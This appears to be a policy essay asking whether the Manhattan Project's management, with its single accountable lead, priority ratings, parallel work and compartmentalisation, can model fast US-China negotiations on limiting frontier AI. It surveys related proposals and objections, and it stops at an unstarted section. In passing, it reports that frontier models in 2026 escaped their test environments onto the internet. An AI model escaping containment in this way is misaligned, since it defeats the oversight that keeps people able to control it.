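# Negotiating AI governance at wartime pace: the Manhattan Project as an organisational model

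## What is proposed, and how the Manhattan Project comes into it

The Manhattan Project was the United States programme of 1942 to 1946 that, with British and Canadian partners, built the first atomic bombs. It went from full-scale work to a first test explosion in about three years, and people who want a government to do something large and urgent have cited it ever since. In AI policy, most of them want the government to build something. Others want governments, above all those of the United States and China, to agree on limits to advanced AI, and worry that ordinary diplomacy will be too slow to keep up with the technology. One answer is to organise the negotiation the way governments organise work in wartime.

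*Wartime-pace diplomacy* is a working term for that answer. It means a negotiation with four features. The negotiators and their support staff work on it full-time. They have first call on government resources, so laboratories and ministries deal with their questions before other business. The person in charge reports to the head of government and can settle disputes between departments. The talks have a fixed end date, which everyone knows from the start. The first three features shorten the work itself. The end date is meant to change what the parties will concede and when, but it can fail, because a government that gains from delay may wait for the deadline to pass.

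*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Superintelligence*, which United States officials in 2026 shorten to "SI", means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. The *delegation* is the group of officials and experts who represent a government in negotiations. The *home team* works in the capital, analysing the other side's proposals and sending the delegation instructions. Arms controllers call this work backstopping. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement.

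### The case for haste

The argument for speed is that AI models could improve greatly during a negotiation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute had reached about the same figure a month earlier for a stricter version of the measure. At that rate, the horizon would double three times during a one-year negotiation, an eightfold increase, and six times during a two-year negotiation, a 64-fold increase.

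One to two years is a realistic guess at how long talks would last, and perhaps an optimistic one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, on the coming dialogue between Washington and Beijing, predicts "at least a one to two year process" before anything emerges. If the talks open when the best model can do sixteen hours of skilled work, or two working days, the figure would be 128 hours (about three working weeks) after one year and 1,024 hours (about half a working year) after two. If delegates began by defining a dangerous model as one that can work unaided for a week, most models on the market would exceed that threshold by the time the talks ended. At the same rate, the figure would grow 512-fold over the three years the Manhattan Project took, so an AI negotiation that only matched the project's speed would be slow by this measure.

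These numbers are less reliable than they look. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the worked example starts at that point. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. From 2019 to 2025 METR found a doubling about every seven months, which would mean a roughly threefold increase in one year and elevenfold in two. Its January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean a 17-fold increase in one year and nearly 300-fold in two. A 64-fold longer task also does not mean a 64-fold greater danger. The weaker claim that models would differ a great deal between the start and end of a two-year negotiation holds even at the slower rate.

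It is a firmer basis for urgency than a forecast date, which can change. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, whose proposal is discussed below, argued for emergency action partly because forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected "weak" artificial general intelligence, a system able to compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, in 2026. By July 2026 the date on Metaculus's list of questions was August 2028. Negotiators who had taken their end date from the earlier forecast would have had to justify continuing.

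The argument also has a gap. The calculation estimates what is lost with each month of talks, but a faster organisation saves only the months that bad organisation would have wasted. Full-time staff will not help much if two governments do not want an agreement, or do not want to open talks.

### Three uses of one name

In AI policy, the Manhattan Project most often serves as a literal model for building the most advanced AI before a rival does. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026). *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025) reports a similar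 remark by Wright, who promised that the United States would win under President Trump.

The comparison has since moved from speeches into policy. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the administration, the executive order behind the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, describes the task as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Wright's department was more emphatic in a post that Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reproduces: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". These speakers take from the 1940s the aim of getting there first and the scale of spending, and do not apply the comparison to negotiators.

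Hammond used the name for a different proposal, a state project to make AI safe. He first made the case in Politico, then at greater length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The project would bring together the heads of the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would use their expertise to build "air-gapped" government data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research and require them to train and test risky models inside those data centres. It would also give academic researchers testbeds for studying the internal workings of large models, and government agencies their own cloud platform for training models on sensitive data.

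Hammond sorts AI work into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work on existing models undisturbed. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the leading system of that spring, they would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to themselves. The largest training runs could take place only in government facilities. The size of a training run might serve as the dividing line, but he expected that it would need lowering whenever someone found a more efficient way to train. This is the moving-target problem from the calculation above, and any treaty on AI would also have to consider his answer to it, a threshold that officials can revise.

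Hammond chose the wartime comparison because he wanted speed. He wrote that policymakers could not afford a "drawn-out interagency process or notice and comment period". During a notice and comment period, United States agencies publish a draft rule and wait for the public's replies. He conceded that the analogy is imperfect, and used it partly to distinguish himself from those who want a pause, since the wartime scientists set out to master the bomb, not to slow it down. His argument that a government could easily outspend the companies is now dated. He estimated that the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in 2023 dollars and that training GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million. Less than two years later, the Trump administration announced Stargate, an AI infrastructure investment that Nolan puts at $500 billion, about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

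Parts of Hammond's plan resemble a negotiation, since rival companies would bargain over the risk tiers under official supervision, with experts present. But he would compel the companies to take part, and no government can compel another to do so. He wanted the United States to build the framework at home first and then extend it abroad, and he pointed out that the idea of an International Atomic Energy Agency goes back to a 1946 report that grew out of the Manhattan Project.

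The third and last use takes the Manhattan Project as a model for organising the talks themselves, including how to recruit people, whom to put in charge, how to get secure lines and interpreters, and when to stop. A limited search found no text that works this out. Many writers compare AI with the bomb, and some call for emergency treaty-making, but none that the search found asks what a chief negotiator could copy from the wartime project. The idea therefore has to be judged on the evidence about its parts.

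### The nearest proposals

The closest proposal comes from the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small alliance of campaigning organisations that Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist and entrepreneur, convened in July 2024. The coalition is named after the 1946 US offer to put atomic energy under international control. That plan failed, and Guerreschi thinks this was partly because of how governments negotiated it. In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, Guerreschi (2024) already called for a different method, an "open intergovernmental constituent assembly", meaning a meeting of states to found a new institution.

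Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, gives the fullest short statement of the proposal. He argues that time is extremely short and that the usual way of making treaties would guarantee failure, as the climate and nuclear talks have shown. He also argues against leaving the job to Washington and Beijing, because nobody outside could judge their progress until they published a finished text, and other states would refuse strict bans and inspections that they had no part in writing. He therefore proposes a "high-bandwidth, and time-bound" diplomatic process modelled on the United States Constitutional Convention of 1787. For what he calls geopolitical realism, he would change that model by giving China, the United States and other powerful states more say in the drafting and a larger share of the benefits.

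This covers two of the four features of wartime-pace diplomacy fairly well. "High-bandwidth" is close to full-time work, and "time-bound" means there is an end date. It leaves out first call on government resources and a lead with the leader's authority.

The Constitutional Convention of 1787 is a rival to the Manhattan Project as a historical model. The delegates met in Philadelphia for about four months, behind closed doors, and produced a complete constitution instead of the amendments they had gone there to draft. That was impressively fast, but they had no fixed closing date, so the Convention is better evidence for concentrated work than for deadlines. The delegates also came from states that already belonged to one confederation, with a common language and similar laws. And they prevented any single state from vetoing the constitution by having it take effect among the ratifying states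 as soon as nine of the thirteen had approved it. An AI treaty has no such way around a holdout if the holdout is China or the United States.

Guerreschi seems to have come to accept that last point. In an appeal from the winter of 2025–26, he writes that a perfect treaty with a hundred signatories would not matter without the United States and China, and that "it is all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. A year earlier he had warned against relying on the two powers to define the treaty. The Coalition now works mainly on persuading about a dozen people around Trump, on the theory that Xi has asked for global AI governance since 2023 and that the American president is the obstacle. Its 356-page strategic memo includes, by its own description, frameworks for treaty-making as well as profiles of the people it hopes to win over. But most of the effort has shifted from planning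 how to negotiate to getting the powers to negotiate at all, a problem that the case for haste leaves unsolved.

Even the nearest proposal has little money or organised work behind it. On its fundraising page in the autumn of 2026, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reported about $70,000 raised and spent, some 2,000 hours of unpaid work, and running costs of roughly $7,500 a month for one full-time director and a part-time operations chief. It had held a first round table in Washington in September, turned the series into private consultations on what a US-China-led treaty would look like, and claimed working channels to four of the twelve power brokers on its list. The coalition is an advocate for the plan, and all these figures are its own.

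Larger groups have published proposals for an agreement itself. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by acting together. The group's *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow the development of superintelligence but cannot prevent it. One contributor, in *Introducing Plan A*, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin".

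The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, goes further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and acknowledges the drawbacks of its proposal. The agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities and giving up the American lead. Verification might leak sensitive information, industry and the financial markets would bear costs, and the regime would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though the institute judges that the present course opens more. A delegation would have to bargain over each of these issues and a home team would have to analyse them, which suggests why such talks would need many people.

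MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the current US-China dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical best practice, not a negotiation or anything like arms control. It would cover cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. If they are right, most of what wartime-pace diplomacy involves is unnecessary, because there is no text to finish. They do want delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, which wartime-pace diplomacy would also require.

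### Objections to the race, and which of them reach the negotiating table

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, makes the best-known case against a national crash programme. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that openly sets out to build superintelligence first would leave its rivals facing either permanent inferiority, if the project works, or a catastrophe that kills them too, if its builders lose control. A Manhattan Project for AI rests on the assumption that rivals will accept this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the rivals would act to prevent it, and in the passages that Nolan quotes they expect "hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions" that undo the security the project was supposed to bring. They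 call the resulting standoff, in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because the others would sabotage it, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist, had already called an AGI race "a suicide race" in response to the 2024 recommendation.

Supporters of a national project have an answer to that paper, drawn from people who were not replying to it. One part is that the race is already on. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that Beijing is applying the real lessons of the 1940s, talent and steady research funding, while Washington risks forgetting them. Trump supplied another part in September 2026, when he told a reporter, "Whoever wins AI wins". Hammond argued in 2023 that advanced AI is coming in any case, short of an implausible worldwide crackdown, and that a state which builds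 dangerous models under guard will at least learn of the danger early. He even allowed that testing such models might give solid grounds for shutting everything down.

The answer addresses only half of the objection. It gives reasons to think that China would not stop if America did, but none to think that China would do nothing while America pulled ahead. If anything, a China with its own large programme has more to protect. It is also unclear how much of the race is real and how much is a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to companies that stood to gain contracts and lighter regulation from it, and argues that it may be wrong about what China is trying to do.

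The commission and the AI Futures Project both believe, however, that China will not slow down alone. In Plan A's scenario, American analysts keep insisting that unilateral restraint would just leave the field to Chinese researchers, which drives Washington to seek a joint regime. The commission concluded from this shared belief that the United States should race, while the AI Futures Project concluded that it should seek a treaty. They differ on whether an agreement that both countries could verify is possible.

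The sabotage objection mostly does not apply to a negotiation, because talks with a rival are not a bid to dominate it. A large, visible, well-staffed negotiating effort may even reassure the rival. The objection would apply if a government ran a crash programme and a crash negotiation at the same time, since the rival would then suspect that the talks were meant to buy time.

Another objection to the comparison applies here almost in full, which is that the bomb belonged to the state, whereas frontier AI belongs to companies. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because Washington started the atomic project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project") that the leading figures today are businessmen with enormous conflicts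 of interest, whereas those of the 1940s were scientists, soldiers and officials. Gibbons, who thinks that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, compares who has the power to decide. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also make momentous decisions alone, but they decide whether to release a model, and the harm would come later, from what other people do with it. In a negotiation, the official at the table may therefore promise things that only a company can deliver. Answering to the president would not give a lead negotiator authority over the firms, so a government would need legal power over them, or their consent, before its signature meant much.

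Priority is also harder to secure. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika reposted in Russian, AI has had no moment like the atomic bombings of 1945 to turn fear into political action. The incidents of 2026, in which frontier models got out of their test environments and onto the internet, alarmed Washington, but their meaning is disputed and they caused no mass harm. The Manhattan Project had first call on people and materials because the country was at war, whereas a negotiating team would be asking for comparable treatment based on a forecast. According to the essay, inspectors can also track nuclear material far more easily than the ingredients of AI, which makes verification slower to design, however fast the talks move.

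Tooze (2026), *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, also argues that people facing uncertainty reach for historical analogies whose unspoken endings are comforting. This criticism applies to the Manhattan Project in either role. Everyone knows that the bomb worked, so the comparison implies, without justification, that an AI negotiation will succeed too. Negotiators also need the other side to sign a treaty, whereas the bomb's designers needed nothing from the enemy.

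The last objection concerns secrecy. An opinion piece in Common Dreams recalls that atomic scientists had doubts about the military use of their work, but wartime secrecy silenced them. They stayed because they believed they had to beat Nazi Germany to the bomb, even after most of that danger had passed. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, also in Common Dreams, concludes that scientists have influence and must answer for how they use it. A negotiation at wartime pace would rely on the same sort of people and have its own secrets, including its fallback positions and what its intelligence services know about the other side's data centres. Such secrets are usually guarded by *compartmentalisation*, the rule that each person learns only what their own task requires. This would make it harder for a technical adviser to see that a draft clause cannot work, or to tell anyone who could change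 it. The objection is also that an emergency body may outlive its emergency. The fixed end date offers some protection against that, provided that somebody outside the team has the power to enforce it.

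## How the Manhattan Project was run, and what carries over to a negotiation

Most of the Manhattan Project was building work. Robert S. Norris, who has written on the general in charge, describes a huge engineering and industrial effort that the Army ran in great secrecy, and thinks that too much attention to a few scientists has distorted the picture. Anyone who wants to run a negotiation the same way could copy the good management that helped make the project fast, but other reasons for its speed applied only because the product was a machine.

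The standard account is *The New World*, the 1962 official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Hewlett had access to classified files, but *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, from The President and the Bomb, advises treating the book as a first draft. One reason is that officials of the Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited the project, could change the text.

### The chain of command

The American bomb effort began slowly. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him that Germany was probably supporting such research. The government made its first outlay, of $6,000, four months later, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official Energy Department history (Gosling, 2010). Work sped up in 1941. Vannevar Bush, who organised American science for the war, gained the right to report directly to the President, and a British study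 gave specific plans for a bomb. By the end of the year a Top Policy Group of five was making the main decisions. Its members were Bush, the chemist James Conant, the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff.

The Army took charge of construction in the summer of 1942 and on 13 August created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name. The first weeks went badly. The scientists were pressing Colonel James Marshall, the district's head, to buy a site in Tennessee at once, but he wanted more study first. Nobody had the power to settle arguments between the soldiers and the scientists. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had obtained the site and a better priority rating for materials.

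Groves answered to a Military Policy Committee, on which the Army, the Navy and Bush's science office each had a representative. The committee answered to the Top Policy Group, which answered to Roosevelt. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which he signed as the committee's chairman, places Groves "in executive charge of the work". Groves later wrote in his memoir that the command channels kept changing but the principle of "always keeping authority and responsibility together" did not. Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025) reprints the passage.

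Diplomacy was not part of this structure. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account the government released in 1945, Roosevelt kept international relations in his own hands and limited Bush to technical liaison. Groves (1963) told an interviewer that Roosevelt would not tell anyone in the State Department about the project. The chain of command is therefore good evidence on how to carry out a decision a government has already made, but no evidence on how to bargain with another government.

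Wartime agencies rationed scarce materials by priority rating. According to a summary of Groves's memoir in bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, he got the project's rating raised from AA-3 to AAA, the highest, by threatening to recommend that the government abandon the project. Three months later, Bush wrote to his superiors that without the highest priorities, delays might make the work not worth continuing for use in the war.

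The project won first call on resources on the basis of weak evidence. Bush thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead, but admitted he had almost no real information. Gosling writes that the Germans were in fact little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. A team that asked for the same priority because of a forecast about AI would have a precedent, though a wartime one.

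The project drew its scientists from whole university laboratories, including those at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley, and the British sent people to every site. It needed large companies for the plants. Groves began trying to recruit the chemical firm DuPont in September 1942, appealing to patriotism and to the President's interest. DuPont's managers resisted, and warned him that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was unlikely even if everything went well. The unusual dangers were a further obstacle, so Bush's committee proposed that the government pay all the costs, defend any lawsuit and cover any damages, including those from an accident that might, with very small probability, destroy all life over a large area. By 1 December DuPont had instructions to start designing and building.

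### Cost, staff and time

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| From the creation of the district (13 August 1942) to the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test (16 July 1945) | 1,068 days, or two years and eleven months |
| Spending to the end of August 1945 | about $1.75 billion |
| Spending to the end of 1946 | $2.19 billion |
| Employees at the peak, in June 1944 | 125,310 |
| Hires to the end of 1946 | about 610,000 |
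| Departures to the end of 1946 | more than 560,000 |
| Monthly turnover, construction at Hanford (the plutonium site, in Washington state) | 20% |
| Monthly turnover, construction at Oak Ridge (the uranium site, in Tennessee) | 17% |
| Monthly turnover, plant operations at Oak Ridge | 6.6% |

The staff figures come from a once-secret personnel report analysed in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), which estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The spending figures are sums from a monthly table in Hewlett and Anderson, which Norris posted in a comment on Wellerstein's article. They show that the usual figure of $2.2 billion, which Gosling gives for the end of the war, includes spending up to December 1946. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the wartime cost at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's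 money and notes that the B-29 bomber cost more.

In December 1942, Bush gave "a good chance" that bomb production would begin by the middle of 1945, and the Trinity test came 16 days after that. He put the total cost at about $400 million, warning that nobody could estimate it exactly, and by the end of the war the bill was more than four times as high. The project nearly kept to its schedule because it could overspend so heavily. When a process disappointed, Groves built more of it. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and wound the magnets with that. A negotiation with a fixed end date can't keep to its schedule by overspending. If the date holds and the parties still disagree, they have to cut the content of the agreement, by leaving topics out or wording them vaguely.

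The three-year figure also leaves out the two years and ten months of preparation between Roosevelt's first briefing, in October 1939, and the creation of the district.

Turnover mattered less to the project than it would to a delegation. A new carpenter could take over from the last one within a day, but a negotiator who leaves takes much of the team's knowledge of the other side. If members of a delegation left at random at the same rate as Oak Ridge's plant operators, the lowest rate in the table, about 44% of the original team would remain after a year. The real share would probably be higher, since newcomers tend to leave sooner than longer-serving members. Health was one of the main reasons for leaving. Among those who resigned from construction at Hanford, 26% cited their own illness and 13% cited illness in the family. Health is therefore a risk to consider before keeping a delegation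 in a remote place for months.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was the part of the project most like a negotiating effort. Wellerstein puts its staff at a couple of thousand at most, a small fraction of the project's workforce.

### Several methods at once

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. Plutonium does not occur in useful amounts in nature, but a nuclear reactor, which the scientists called a pile, can make it from uranium. By May 1942 the project was studying four methods, three for separating uranium and one for making plutonium. Its scientific leaders could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four.

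Groves wanted a choice by the end of the year and called meetings in November to make it. The committees dropped the centrifuge method and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three without building pilot plants first. Groves sent his order to DuPont the day before physicists in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which proved that a pile could work.

Skipping the pilot plants led to failures and delays. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and magnet coils shorted out. Groves shut down the first unit in December 1943, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant went up before anyone could make the porous barrier it depended on. Groves eventually used the separation methods in sequence rather than choosing one, with partly enriched uranium from one plant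 becoming the raw material for the next.

Parallel work also saved the plutonium bomb. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), describes two designs at Los Alamos, a gun that shot one piece of nuclear material into another and an implosion device that squeezed the material inward with ordinary explosives. Several of the staff strongly favoured the gun, which seemed almost certain to work, and implosion was neglected until the mathematician John von Neumann produced calculations supporting it in 1943. In the spring of 1944, plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge was found to contain a second form of the element that would make a plutonium gun go off too early. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told Conant early in July, and on 17 July the project's leaders met in Chicago and gave up the plutonium gun. Groves reported in August that if implosion failed too,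 he could deliver one bomb around 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year.

It was lucky that this pilot existed, in a project that had skipped most of the others.

### Compartmentalisation, and the exception at Los Alamos

Groves wanted each member of the project to understand his own part of the work, "that, and nothing more". Most workers in the new towns did not know what they were making, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, and many found out from the radio after the bombing of Hiroshima.

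In his 1963 interview, Groves said that he wanted to keep the project's secrets from Russia and every other nation, as well as from Germany and Japan. The American government was paying for the work, and he did not think he had the right to give away something that belonged to the American people. Gosling thinks secrecy also helped Groves by letting him take decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". As long as the White House backed him, he had money and did not need to explain himself.

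Secrecy meant that people with a problem did not always know who had an answer. The physicist Philip Abelson was working for the Navy on thermal diffusion, another way to separate uranium. Roosevelt had told the Army to keep the Navy out of its deliberations, and Groves was not up to date on Abelson's progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944, when the two main separation plants were both in serious trouble. Groves saw the method's value at once and gave a contractor ninety days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation, compared with 100 in Abelson's. The delay was only partly due to secrecy, since Bush and Conant had known of the method in 1942 and judged it too slow.

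Los Alamos worked differently. The scientists belonged to specialised divisions, but Oppenheimer insisted that they be free to talk to colleagues in other divisions, and he held a weekly colloquium that Groves disliked but tolerated. This suited the work because the weapon's design depended on facts that chemists, physicists and explosives experts were still discovering. When one group's tests showed that the plutonium was unsuitable for a gun-type bomb, the laboratory could reorganise around implosion within weeks.

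Openness also helped spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the implosion design. Tighter rules might not have stopped him, since he needed to know about implosion for his own work. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that Groves's security staff listened in on telephone calls and read the mail at Los Alamos but caught no spy there.

### What a negotiation could copy

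A single accountable lead is the easiest feature to copy. The weeks before and after Groves's appointment come close to a natural experiment, because the scientists, site and shortage of materials stayed the same, though it is only one case and the Military Policy Committee was also new. Today's American government looks more like the project before Groves, with authority and responsibility in different hands. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, knows most about evaluating frontier models but has no power over their release, while the security agencies have that power but lack the specialised skill.

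A chief negotiator would have a harder job than Groves in one respect. Groves had one aim, a bomb in time for the war, and could settle most disputes by asking which option was faster. Departments that disagree over an AI treaty would be defending different interests, such as commercial secrets, military uses of AI and the ability to inspect the other side. The negotiator cannot settle these disputes by choosing the faster option, so the head of government has to rank the interests first.

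The project's priority access to materials such as copper carries over to a negotiation as priority access to people's time. The equivalent of an AAA rating might be a rule that a ministry or national laboratory must release a named expert within days and answer the delegation's technical questions ahead of its other work. The project also often took on laboratories as working units, which is worth copying because people who already work together become useful sooner.

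Parallel drafting is worth the trouble only if the drafts ask for different concessions. A delegation could draft three versions of the verification clause, one that relies on counting chips, one on visits to data centres and one on software that monitors large training runs. If each version had an even chance of failing, and for unrelated reasons, all three would fail only one time in eight. But versions often fail for the same reason. A government that will not accept foreign inspectors, for example, will reject every version that needs them.

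Drafting several versions of an agreement at once can also do harm. Work on the implosion bomb did not make the gun-type bomb harder to build, but if a delegation accidentally reveals its weaker draft, the other side will hold out for it. Experts from both countries could avoid this by writing all the versions together, on the understanding that none of them commits either government. Politicians would still choose among them.

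That would be easier if the experts shared a site for the length of the talks, as at Los Alamos. A lawyer who drafts a monitoring clause that is legally sound but technically useless will find out sooner if the chip engineer is down the corridor. Everyone at Los Alamos was supposed to be on the same side, but negotiators would not be, so they would need rules about which information to share. Every expert at the site, from either country, could see draft text and methods of verification, while each team would keep its intelligence and fallback positions to itself. This would partly answer the objection that secrecy keeps technical advisers from spotting a clause that cannot work.

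### Where the comparison fails

The comparison fails most seriously because a negotiation requires the other government's consent. Groves needed consent too, as the British accepted American leadership reluctantly and DuPont did not want the job. The government offered to take on the risks of the work, and a negotiator can likewise look for the particular risk that holds the other side back and offer to take on some of it. But DuPont wanted the United States to win the war, while a rival power may prefer to have no agreement. Good organisation does not make a rival willing, but a rival may be willing only briefly, and a government with its staff and drafts ready can use that time.

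Money can buy some of the things an agreement needs, such as monitoring equipment, secure places to test it and compensation for whoever gives something up, but it cannot buy agreement itself in the way it bought uranium. A government may reasonably refuse to sign until it knows that the monitoring works, and spending can help with that, but not with a dispute over which country gets to stay ahead.

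A treaty also has no physical test of success. Everyone at the Trinity site could see that the bomb worked, while a signature proves only that the parties agreed on a text. It takes years to see whether they comply, and a well-hidden breach may never be found. The best answer is to test the treaty's parts, as the project did with its pilot pile. Inspectors from one country could visit a data centre in the other while its staff try to hide a forbidden training run. If the inspectors miss it, the negotiators know that they must rewrite the clause. Such a trial would test whether inspectors can catch cheating, but not whether a government would respond to it.

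Private control of AI technology is a weaker objection to the Manhattan Project model than it may seem, because companies also built and ran most of the project's big plants. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. The main difference is that the wartime contractors depended on the government, which was their only customer for this work and paid for everything. AI companies have their own money and customers, and they know more about their models than any official does. Asia Society notes that they let CAISI test their models only by voluntary arrangement. A government could still borrow from the DuPont contract by offering the companies something they cannot get alone, perhaps protection from lawsuits or assurance that their competitors will face the same limits, in return for binding commitments. The companies would make those commitments before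 the delegation promises anything on their behalf.

A treaty has to be ratified and then outlast the team that wrote it. Secrecy spared Groves from having to persuade Congress in public, but an American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where a team that has worked quickly and in isolation may have little support. The Manhattan Project also held up poorly after it succeeded. More than 10,000 people left as the war ended, and Wellerstein describes an organisation that decayed while Congress dithered over what should replace it.

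Bush's committee foresaw some of this. Its report of December 1942 warned that atomic power would raise post-war international questions "of the greatest gravity", and asked the President for instructions "at the appropriate time". Negotiators could settle the succession much earlier by involving the officials who will run the agreement from the start and naming a permanent body in the text. The first official US-China dialogue on AI, in 2024, did not continue after the change of administration. Asia Society blames this mainly on its dependence on generalist diplomats and White House staff instead of institutions with technical capacity and authority. Such planning should help an agreement last, but it would do less for ratification, because a determined third of the Senate can block even a well-prepared text.

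### Two other models from emergencies

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines, in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December. The programme backed several types of vaccine at once, promised to buy doses and paid for manufacturing before trials ended, while the companies kept their scientists and technology. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye recommends Warp Speed over the Manhattan Project as a model for building advanced AI. He cites a workshop of forecasters and policy experts who doubted that the government could run AI research directly, because the talent is in private firms. In his version, the government would set definitions and benchmarks, fund some research, coordinate computing power and provide security. He is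 "certain" that this would produce an automated AI researcher within a year, but gives no argument for the date.

Warp Speed avoids the failure over private ownership, since it was a partnership with companies from the beginning. It also had a clear test of success, because an outside regulator judged its clinical trials, but a negotiation would not have that test. The programme offers no lessons on the other three failures, because no rival had to agree to the vaccines, money could buy most of what was missing, and nobody had to keep a promise for decades. It is therefore useful for the domestic side of a negotiation. A government could, for instance, publish a standard for monitoring equipment and promise to buy whatever meets it, so that companies start work before the delegations have agreed on a text.

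*The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a model that addresses consent directly. It compares MIRI's proposed halt to superintelligence with the military coalitions that rivals have formed against a common enemy. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that such coalitions form because a serious enough threat makes rivals set aside old rivalries. They also make great expense acceptable, as when the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the Second World War at its peak.

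If both governments saw superintelligence as that kind of threat, the failure over consent would largely disappear, and so would much of the difficulty about money, because neither would need paying to defend itself. But they may not see it that way. MIRI lists only coalitions that formed, which leaves out failures such as the summer of 1939, when the German threat was plain and Britain and France sought an alliance with the Soviet Union, but Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead. He joined the Allies only after Germany invaded in 1941. Most of the coalitions on the list likewise faced an enemy that had already attacked someone. MIRI concedes that one could call the AI threat unclear, not truly external or impossible to defeat, and expects it to become clearer with time. In the scenario MIRI finds plausible, one power is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other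 is doubtful enough to hesitate, so they would have much less reason to cooperate than two governments under attack.

Three problems remain. MIRI expects some technology companies to be hostile to a halt, and the model gives governments a reason to overcome them but doesn't show how. Success is also harder to recognise than in a war, because no enemy surrenders. Durability may be the worst problem, because MIRI writes that coalitions "only last so long as their threat does" but thinks a halt might have to last for decades. It answers that allies can plan for afterwards while the danger still holds them together, as the wartime Allies did when they designed the post-war financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944. But they did not manage this for the atomic bomb, which the United States and Britain were building without telling the Soviet Union.

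## Atomic diplomacy from 1943 to 1946

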